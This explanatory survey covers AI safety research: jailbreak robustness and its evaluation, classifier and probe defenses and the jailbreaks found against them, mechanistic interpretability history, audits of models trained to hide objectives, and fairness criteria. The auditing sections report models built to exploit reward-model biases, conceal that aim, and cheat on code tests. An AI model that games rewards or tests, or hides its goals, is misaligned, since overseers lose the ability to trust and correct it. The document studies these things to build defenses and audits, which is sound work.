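Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so the rule "change each pixel by at most 8/255" lets an attacker shift each pixel's brightness by about 3 percent of the full range. The rest is then fairly simple. The attacker wins if the classifier gives a wrong label, gradient methods find strong attacks, and the score is the classifier's accuracy on a fixed set of altered pictures. For a chatbot, the equivalent rule is roughly "never produce harmful text". Rando and colleagues argued in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that problems like this are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

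The word "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched a model's output for set phrases. People without expert knowledge also struggle to judge harm, since they can't tell whether bomb instructions would work. Not every harmful output reveals a weakness, because a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

Chatbot research also lacks a natural limit on the inputs an attacker may use. In image research, the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker swaps a photo of a cat for a photo of a dog, "dog" becomes the correct answer, and a classifier that gives it has not been fooled. Researchers therefore had to limit attackers to changes that left the cat recognizable. A chatbot should withhold instructions for a weapon whatever the input is, so researchers have no reason to exclude any input.

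Some studies go further and let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. This makes sense for language models because someone who wants dangerous instructions doesn't care if the altered model has become worse at everything else. It would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can retrain one to be inaccurate.

Language models can be attacked in a huge number of ways, and computers search for attacks less effectively in text than in images. Pixel values vary smoothly, so a gradient shows which way to change them. Text consists of separate words with no small steps between them, and harm is hard to express as a number that an algorithm can maximize. According to Rando and colleagues, people still find worse failures than automated search does. This undermines adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, because training against the worst case requires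 an algorithm that can find attacks close to the worst case.

Certified defenses have the same problem, since they need both a set of allowed inputs and a definition of a wrong answer. Developers have fallen back on improvised methods. They train models on attacks that have already succeeded, disturb the model's internal numbers during training, add separate filters, or randomly alter prompts before the model processes them. Rando and colleagues complain that nobody can state precisely how much security any of these methods provides. The original tests of some methods overestimated their security.

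Researchers usually test a defense by using another language model to judge whether answers are harmful. These judges are less accurate than people, and many count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. An attack may also cause the judge to misclassify an answer. The problem is most awkward when a defense filters outputs with a model similar to the judge. The defense can then get a near-perfect score because the judge misses the same harmful outputs as the filter.

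A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so a fair test must also measure how useful it remains across an open-ended range of tasks. If the model is proprietary, the company may change it without notice before anyone can repeat the test.

Robustness researchers now faced much the same problem that Christiano had described in 2018, but they lacked the very capable overseer he had hoped for. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which language-model judges often did only slightly better than random guessing.

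### Smaller problems

Schwinn and colleagues identified the same difficulty and proposed splitting the problem into parts. They objected that benchmarks measure alignment and robustness together. For example, some benchmarks count it as a failure if a model reproduces copyrighted text. But some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models may do it without any attack. A bad score then reflects a design choice and isn't evidence of how well the model resists attack.

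They suggested narrow tests in which failure is easy to recognize, such as whether a user can get a model to write a slur. They also suggested a test that needs no judge. A developer trains a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input, and researchers try to extract the key. Since a successful input is known to exist, an attack algorithm that can't find one is too weak.

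Researchers working on image classifiers could check their tests by letting an attacker change a picture without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, so if a defense seemed to survive it, the test was faulty. This check doesn't work for chatbots, because even unlimited attacks often fail without considerable manual effort.

Schwinn and colleagues also wanted academics to focus on open models, including fairly small ones, compare results on public leaderboards, and care less about breaking the newest proprietary system. They doubted that outsiders would correct mistakes as reliably as they had in image research, where later attacks broke more than 50 defenses published at leading conferences. Similar checks on language models take far more time and computation, and many researchers lack the resources or the incentive to do them.

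Past image research gives reasons for and against this plan. Exact rules let researchers expose failed defenses, but as Gilmer and colleagues complained, work on small pixel changes did not carry over to real attacks. Schwinn and colleagues concede that this could happen again. People, rather than search algorithms, discovered simple rewordings of a request that have got past most leading models. A real attacker also has to get past filters and monitoring. Narrow benchmarks are therefore probably most useful for comparing attack algorithms, and a good score on one would be weak evidence that a product is safe.

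Rando and colleagues also favor small, formal problems for scientific work, though they think attacks on real products are worth demonstrating when the danger is clear. They consider several objections to their pessimism. One is that researchers may have moved from toy problems to real ones, so slow progress is to be expected.

Jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a chatbot can always refuse to explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must label guacamole "guacamole" but never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues replied that such a ban is still hard to define or test, because dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including pieces that look harmless separately.

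Two further objections, which depend on evidence, are that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones and that layers of safeguards may make failures acceptably rare. Rando and colleagues answered that attacks may be getting harder on average while the worst case has barely improved, and that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret defenses. They had already circulated a version of the paper in 2025, so much of the best evidence on both points is newer than their argument.

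### Defenses in use

By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work for a range of harmful requests, in every system whose safeguards it had tested. But some systems had become harder to jailbreak. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse, but more than 7 hours and a new method for the second.

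Biological misuse is one of the best defended subjects. The institute found much less progress on other subjects, at some other companies, and for open models, whose users can remove the safeguards. More capable models were also not much better at resisting attacks, which fits the results from Go. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a standard capability test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them.

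One result of such effort is Anthropic's "Constitutional Classifiers", separate models that screen a chatbot's conversations and block those about making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from a written set of rules. The first published version required 23 percent more computation and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described several improvements. Its co-authors included Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 RLHF paper.

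The original system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer. Because an answer can look harmless when read without its prompt, Cunningham and colleagues switched to a single classifier that reads both together while the chatbot is writing. This cost 50% more, so they then put a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one, which checked only the conversations that the first found suspicious.

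In the final design, a linear probe does the first check. It is a linear classifier, the simple kind that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, and its inputs are numbers from inside the chatbot. The chatbot computes those numbers anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and for those conversations a weighted combination of the two scores decides whether to block:

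final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe must score an answer before it is finished, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. If a harmful conversation and a harmless one began with the same innocent sentences, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent estimate of harm throughout those sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the points where the probe's estimate of harm was highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) during training, so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

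An attacker can influence the probe only indirectly, by choosing text that changes the chatbot's internal numbers. That makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Rando and colleagues noted that similar detectors seemed to catch adversarial images until newer attacks evaded them.

People tested each design by trying to find a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. Language models graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is a method that worked on more than five of the eight questions. The figures come from Cunningham and colleagues.

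| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the last gain in robustness is uncertain. At the third design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced fewer than two vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one is hardly evidence of improvement. Even at the original design's rate, they would have produced only about four.

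Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and none found a method that got harmful answers to all eight questions. None had found one for the third design either, but experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Paid testers' failure to find a jailbreak therefore shows that finding one takes a lot of work, but it is only weak evidence that none exists.

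In July 2026, FAR.AI ran an outside comparison of four leading models, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

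Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. Of the experts' combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 worked on Gemini. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a statistical lower bound of $14,000 for the cost of finding one for either model, and the true cost could be much higher.

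These results are strong evidence of at least some progress, since two companies' defenses withstood hundreds of attacks that broke a competitor's. But they don't show how well the defenses would hold up in the worst case, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which revealed the weaknesses of so many defenses in image research. They presented their test as a minimum standard, which an insecure model could still pass. The results also can't be combined with the others into one trend, because the UK institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI each defined "universal" differently.

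A defense that only makes attacks harder may still be worth having. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the day when dangerous uses become cheap and widespread, which gives society time to prepare. The delay is temporary because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling.

### How bad is a jailbreak?

A month before FAR.AI's test, Claude Fable 5 was the subject of a dispute over how serious a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

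The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the government reportedly imposed the controls because Amazon had discovered a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and argued that it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after working with Anthropic on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts.

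After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, regardless of the other factors.

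Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have counted as severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, so harm depends on both the text and what attackers can already do. This is another reason "never produce harmful text" is hard to turn into a test.

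Classifiers probably also block honest users more often in cybersecurity than the 0.05 percent in the table, which comes from weapons classifiers on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Defenders, like attackers, search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many low-risk and harmless requests, and made this "safety margin" larger than on previous models. The UK AI Security Institute notes that subjects with fewer legitimate uses may be easier to defend without getting in the way of beneficial work.

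## How did mechanistic interpretability separate from explainability research?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse engineer a neural network's internal computations. Chris Olah, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", coined the term in 2020 to distinguish this work from the explanation methods then common in computer vision, some of which had recently suffered embarrassing test failures. Olah and others soon moved from image models to language models, which an established community was already studying with many of the same techniques. After that, the two groups differed more in who their members were, why they did the work and what they read than in their methods.

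### A score for each feature

Much explainability research produces post-hoc explanations, which account for a trained model's decision after it is made. Many of them give each input feature a score. A simple way to get these scores is to alter the input and see how the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which does this for any classifier.

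Suppose a model diagnoses flu in a patient who is sneezing, has a headache and doesn't feel tired. LIME makes copies of the patient's record with some of these facts deleted and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Sneezing and headache might get positive weights and the lack of fatigue a negative one. A doctor can compare these weights with medical knowledge.

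LIME can reveal that a model is right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. But LIME's weighted sum describes the model's behavior only near one input, and may be wrong even there if that behavior is very irregular.

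LIME's rule for weighting the altered records was a matter of judgment. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that only one set of scores, the Shapley values from game theory, has three desirable properties. The scores add up to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

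Suppose a bank's model gives applicants 60 points on average, but gives one applicant 30, and the bank refuses them. Knowing only the applicant's low income lowers the expected score from 60 to 40, and knowing only their low savings lowers it to 50. Knowing both lowers it to 20, because a low income counts for more when savings are also low. Knowing the address always adds 10 points. Because the effect of income depends on whether savings are already known, and vice versa, the Shapley value averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be revealed.

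| Order in which features become known | Income | Savings | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, address | −20 | −20 | +10 |
| Income, address, savings | −20 | −20 | +10 |
| Savings, income, address | −30 | −10 | +10 |
| Savings, address, income | −30 | −10 | +10 |
| Address, income, savings | −20 | −20 | +10 |
| Address, savings, income | −30 | −10 | +10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −25 | −15 | +10 |

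The three averages add up to −30, exactly the gap between this applicant and the average one. The general formula is:

φᵢ = sum over K of [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(K and i) − f(K) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, n is the number of features, K is a set of features already known, and f is the expected output given the known features. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in K come before i.

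With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them. A common shortcut for treating a feature as unknown is to fill in values from other people's records as if the features were independent. Income and address are usually related, so the scores partly reflect the assumption of independence.

For image classifiers, researchers often used gradients instead. If S(x) is the network's score for a class such as "bird" on picture x, the simplest saliency map is:

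E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A saliency map highlights the pixels where a slight change would most affect a network's score. The fast gradient sign attack uses a very similar calculation to fool a network.

### Maps that ignored the model

A saliency map looks convincing if it highlights the bird in a picture of a bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depended on the model at all. The test came from within the trustworthy machine learning program, since their colleagues on the paper included Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on adversarial examples, and Moritz Hardt, who had helped define a group fairness criterion.

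Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so an informative map should change completely. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, did not change however many layers the researchers randomized.

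"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can memorize but can't learn anything useful from. Guided Backpropagation's maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as they might have for a network that could recognize digits. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same map as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

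The maps looked plausible because they traced outlines. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures. With some other methods, the bird's outline remained visible after several of the model's layers had been randomized, so anyone judging by eye could have missed that the scores' signs had changed almost at random.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the task. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful on other tasks. Researchers have kept using the test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image explanation.

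Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to post-hoc explanation altogether. She argued that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the model, making the model unnecessary, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that always matches the model's predictions may rely on different features. For example, a model may predict rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A rule based on race could match the model's predictions well but misrepresent how it makes them.

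Rudin also complained that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For one picture, a network's map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as its map of the evidence for "flute".

Rudin instead proposed using models that people can read directly. A model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs. Many researchers assumed that such simple models are less accurate. DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI program included a chart of this trade-off, but Rudin pointed out that the chart was not based on data.

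Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as court records. No one has built a three-rule model that can replace a chatbot, so researchers who want to understand a chatbot have to study it after training. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) accordingly classifies mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc method. Rudin's warning about simplified accounts therefore also applies to mechanistic interpretability, even though its goal is to describe the computation itself.

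### From image circuits to language

Olah's term first appeared in a series of articles on image classifiers that OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. The researchers looked for "features", such as neurons that respond to curves, and for "circuits", the weighted connections through which a network combines simple features into more complex ones. A circuit is meant to show what the network does with the part of the picture it uses, which Rudin found missing from saliency maps.

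*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability". Olah has confirmed that the term was meant to distinguish circuits research from saliency methods, which Adebayo and colleagues, among others, had questioned. After moving to Anthropic, several of the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021 and compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

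One well-known finding in mechanistic interpretability concerns "induction heads". Given the text "ABABA", a language model can predict that B comes next because some parts of the network find an earlier A and others retrieve what followed it. Earlier research had described single attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words, and the newer work explained how pairs of them work in combination.

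Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but much less so in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. NLP researchers had been examining the insides of neural networks since at least 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular workshops at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

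Outsiders could easily miss the older natural language processing (NLP) literature because machine learning research still centered on images. Papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning were over three times as likely to cite work from the main computer vision conference as from any ACL conference. Saphra and Wiegreffe contributed to the older NLP literature, so their account comes mainly from one side of the dispute, but it gives dates and papers that readers can check.

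### Who used the methods first?

Activation patching is one of the main ways to test whether part of a network causes a behavior. Researchers run a model on two inputs, such as sentences about Paris and Tokyo, copy some of the network's internal numbers from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Jesse Vig's and Atticus Geiger's teams with first applying it to neural networks in 2020, while Neel Nanda's popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper. The main contribution of mechanistic interpretability researchers was to use such interventions to search for whole circuits that reproduce a model's behavior on a narrow task.

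NLP researchers were already training probes, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak defense, by 2016. They looked for linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, and soon found that without proper controls, many probes seemed to get more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and limits on how complicated a probe could be. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later concentrated on simple linear probes and used them to look for properties such as truthfulness, but inherited the problem that a probe may find information the model never uses.

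Sparse autoencoders have the longest history. They start from the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in its internal space and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions by approximating the network's internal state x as:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z is the amount of it present, which is nearly always zero. Training penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many directions at once. Researchers then give a direction a label, such as "legal terminology", based on the text that activates it most strongly.

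Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding in 1996 to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Andrew Ng wrote about sparse autoencoders in 2011. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied a similar idea to word representations in 2015, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied it to the internal states of modern language models in 2021. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) cites the 2015 work.

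In 2023, a paper from Anthropic and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* made sparse autoencoders popular in mechanistic interpretability. An author of the second paper had been through MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. The newcomers' largest contribution to the method was scale. They and others soon trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and used language models to label far more features than people could inspect.

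### The quarrel over rediscovery

Many of the newcomers to mechanistic interpretability came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They had often joined because of arguments that AI might endanger humanity. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared findings on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI progress. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and the newcomers could mistake those researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest.

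The newcomers clashed with established researchers when they began publishing at academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues important but complained that it left out about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing. Reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often started with work from 2021 or 2022, so new researchers were unlikely to find the earlier work.

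Part of the confusion was over the word "mechanistic", for which Saphra and Wiegreffe identified four meanings. The narrow technical sense covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a network's insides. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever the newcomers' community produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research.

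Work can be mechanistic in the narrow technical sense but not in the narrow cultural one, as with a BlackboxNLP paper that intervenes on a network's neurons. The reverse may be true of a forum post that only notes which topics activate a neuron. In his guide, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper he credited with the technique.

The complaints about citations seem fair, but the newcomers did more than repeat old work. They ultimately aimed to recover the algorithms a network runs, and many hoped this would reveal dangerous behavior that ordinary testing misses. NLP researchers were often more interested in how networks represent grammar. The newcomers also brought money, students and public attention. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with the whole field's new popularity, which helps explain why many NLP researchers started calling their own work mechanistic.

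The boundary has since blurred. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel in 2023, and events now often include speakers from both groups. Mechanistic interpretability researchers now even use gradient-based attribution, the approach the term was meant to exclude. Publication counts are a poor guide to the size of either group. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 960 works on interpretable machine learning from 2024 in one academic database but only 23 on mechanistic interpretability, partly because such databases omit blogs and forums.

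### Have saliency's failures recurred?

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the 2018 test to sparse autoencoders. They trained the autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. A separate language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where in a text the feature would be active. More accurate predictions were supposed to mean that the feature was more interpretable.

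In many cases, especially with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Replacing the input words with noise lowered scores to close to chance. Features from random networks probably scored well because even a random network passes along some information about which word it received. A feature that is active only for the word "bank" is easy to describe but reveals nothing about what the network learned.

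However, features from random networks tended to respond to just one or a few words, while those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety. This problem is milder than the one with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same when the network changed, because here the explanations did change but the usual score didn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues credit the test to Adebayo and colleagues, so this is a documented case of mechanistic interpretability researchers borrowing from the explainability research their field had broken away from.

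In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took the criticism further using artificial data. They mixed 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder to recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. But three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders found the common directions and missed nearly all the rest.

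Korznikov and colleagues compared normal sparse autoencoders on real language models with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at identifying a topic or sentiment from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing one fact in a model's answer without changing others.

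These near-ties slightly overstate the case, because the restricted directions still had room to learn. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, which let them turn by up to 37 degrees. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one type of autoencoder accounted for 58 percent of the variation, compared with 85 percent with normal training, and editing facts worked less well. Training therefore does improve sparse autoencoders, but high scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that they have found the concepts a network uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of the method.

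### Looking for planted objectives

A more practical test of these tools is whether they help people find something wrong with a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025, described a contest at Anthropic. The co-authors included Daniel Ziegler, who had led Redwood's injury project, and Olah. The team trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in RLHF would score highly, even if users would not want it, and to conceal this objective.

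Researchers first trained a language model on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. A team that could not use sparse autoencoders took six hours. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

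Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search of the training data could have replicated the fastest solution, which had looked like a success for sparse autoencoders. They also found other uses of sparse autoencoders that outperformed such a search. The contest can't rank the tools reliably because it had only four teams, which differed in size and background. Access to the training data seems to have mattered most.

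In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator found the behavior 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without examining the model's internals. The tool had a second language model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Sparse autoencoders added little overall.

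There were exceptions. In one set of models, some of which had a hidden bias against AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 attempts to 8, though the plain-text method succeeded in 15. In another case, a sparse autoencoder correctly pointed to programming problems, but the agent didn't work out that the model was cheating on code tests by writing the expected answers into its code. Some of the weakness therefore comes from the agent's limited ability to use the evidence, and a better investigator might get more from the same tool.

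Tools that look inside a model helped find hidden behaviors in some of the easier models, but slightly lowered the success rate on models trained most strongly to hide them. The behaviors had been planted deliberately, and may be easier to find than flaws that emerge gradually during ordinary training.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have done better with a newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Neither copy is directly rewarded for being truthful, but the numbers should be hard to recover from a description that contains no information about them.

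The Anthropic team tested this on the model with the chocolate bias. AI agents with the new tool found the hidden objective even without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when agents could search the documents about reward models and had no later training data to distract them, search alone worked well and the new tool added nothing.

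It has also been useful on a model that nobody had sabotaged. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

As with saliency maps, the main danger is that the explanations look convincing even when they are wrong. The written descriptions are usually right about the general subject but sometimes contain invented details, such as a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighboring words and check important claims by other means. In one test, they changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted it back into internal numbers and added the difference to the model's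 state. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

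## What did alignment research take from fairness research, and what did it leave out?

Alignment researchers borrowed tests for stereotypes and a format for reporting a model's weaknesses from fairness research, and they trained chatbots to avoid discrimination. They made little use of formal fairness criteria and left out most of the research on institutions, appeals and the participation of affected groups. In the 2020s, training a single chatbot on many people's judgments raised the question of how one system should treat people who want or need different things, which fairness researchers already knew well.

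### Which rates should be equal?

Suppose a bank's model decides who gets a loan. Let A be an applicant's social group, Y whether they would repay (1 for yes) and Ŷ the model's decision. Group fairness criteria differ in which rate they require to be equal across groups.

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeated two objections to demographic parity. A bank could satisfy it by lending to good borrowers in one group and bad ones in the other, which might happen by accident if the bank had little data on the second group. And if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every repayment correctly.

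Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds. Under this criterion, a lending model must approve the same share of each group among people who would repay, and the same share of each group among people who would default. A model that predicts perfectly always meets the criterion. They also showed how to adjust an existing model to meet it without retraining, by using different cutoffs for different groups and sometimes a little randomness.

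Predictive parity starts from the decision instead of the outcome. Among the people the model approves, the same share of each group must go on to repay:

Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

In 2016 these criteria came into conflict over COMPAS, the commercial risk score that Rudin later compared with three simple rules. Reporters at the news organization ProPublica used a public records request to get scores for 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, then searched criminal records to see who was arrested for a new crime within two years (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The table uses ProPublica's counts for 6,150 of these people, and "flagged" means a medium or high score.

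| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants | Criterion that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 59% | 35% | Demographic parity |
| Flagged, out of those not rearrested (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% | Equalized odds |
| Not flagged, out of those rearrested (miss rate) | 28% | 48% | Equalized odds |
| Rearrested, out of those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% | Predictive parity |
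| Rearrested, out of everyone (base rate) | 51% | 39% | None |

ProPublica concluded from the false positive and miss rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the score was about equally predictive for Black and white defendants, and both sides' calculations were correct.

### Why no adjustment could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that better engineering could not have settled the dispute. In any group, the rates obey this equation:

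FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a score that predicts reoffending has 80 percent precision and a 20 percent miss rate in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of the first group will reoffend, but only a fifth of the second.

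| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a high score as a harmless person in the second. A court could equalize the false positive rates by flagging another 120 harmless people in the second group, but precision in that group would fall to 50 percent.

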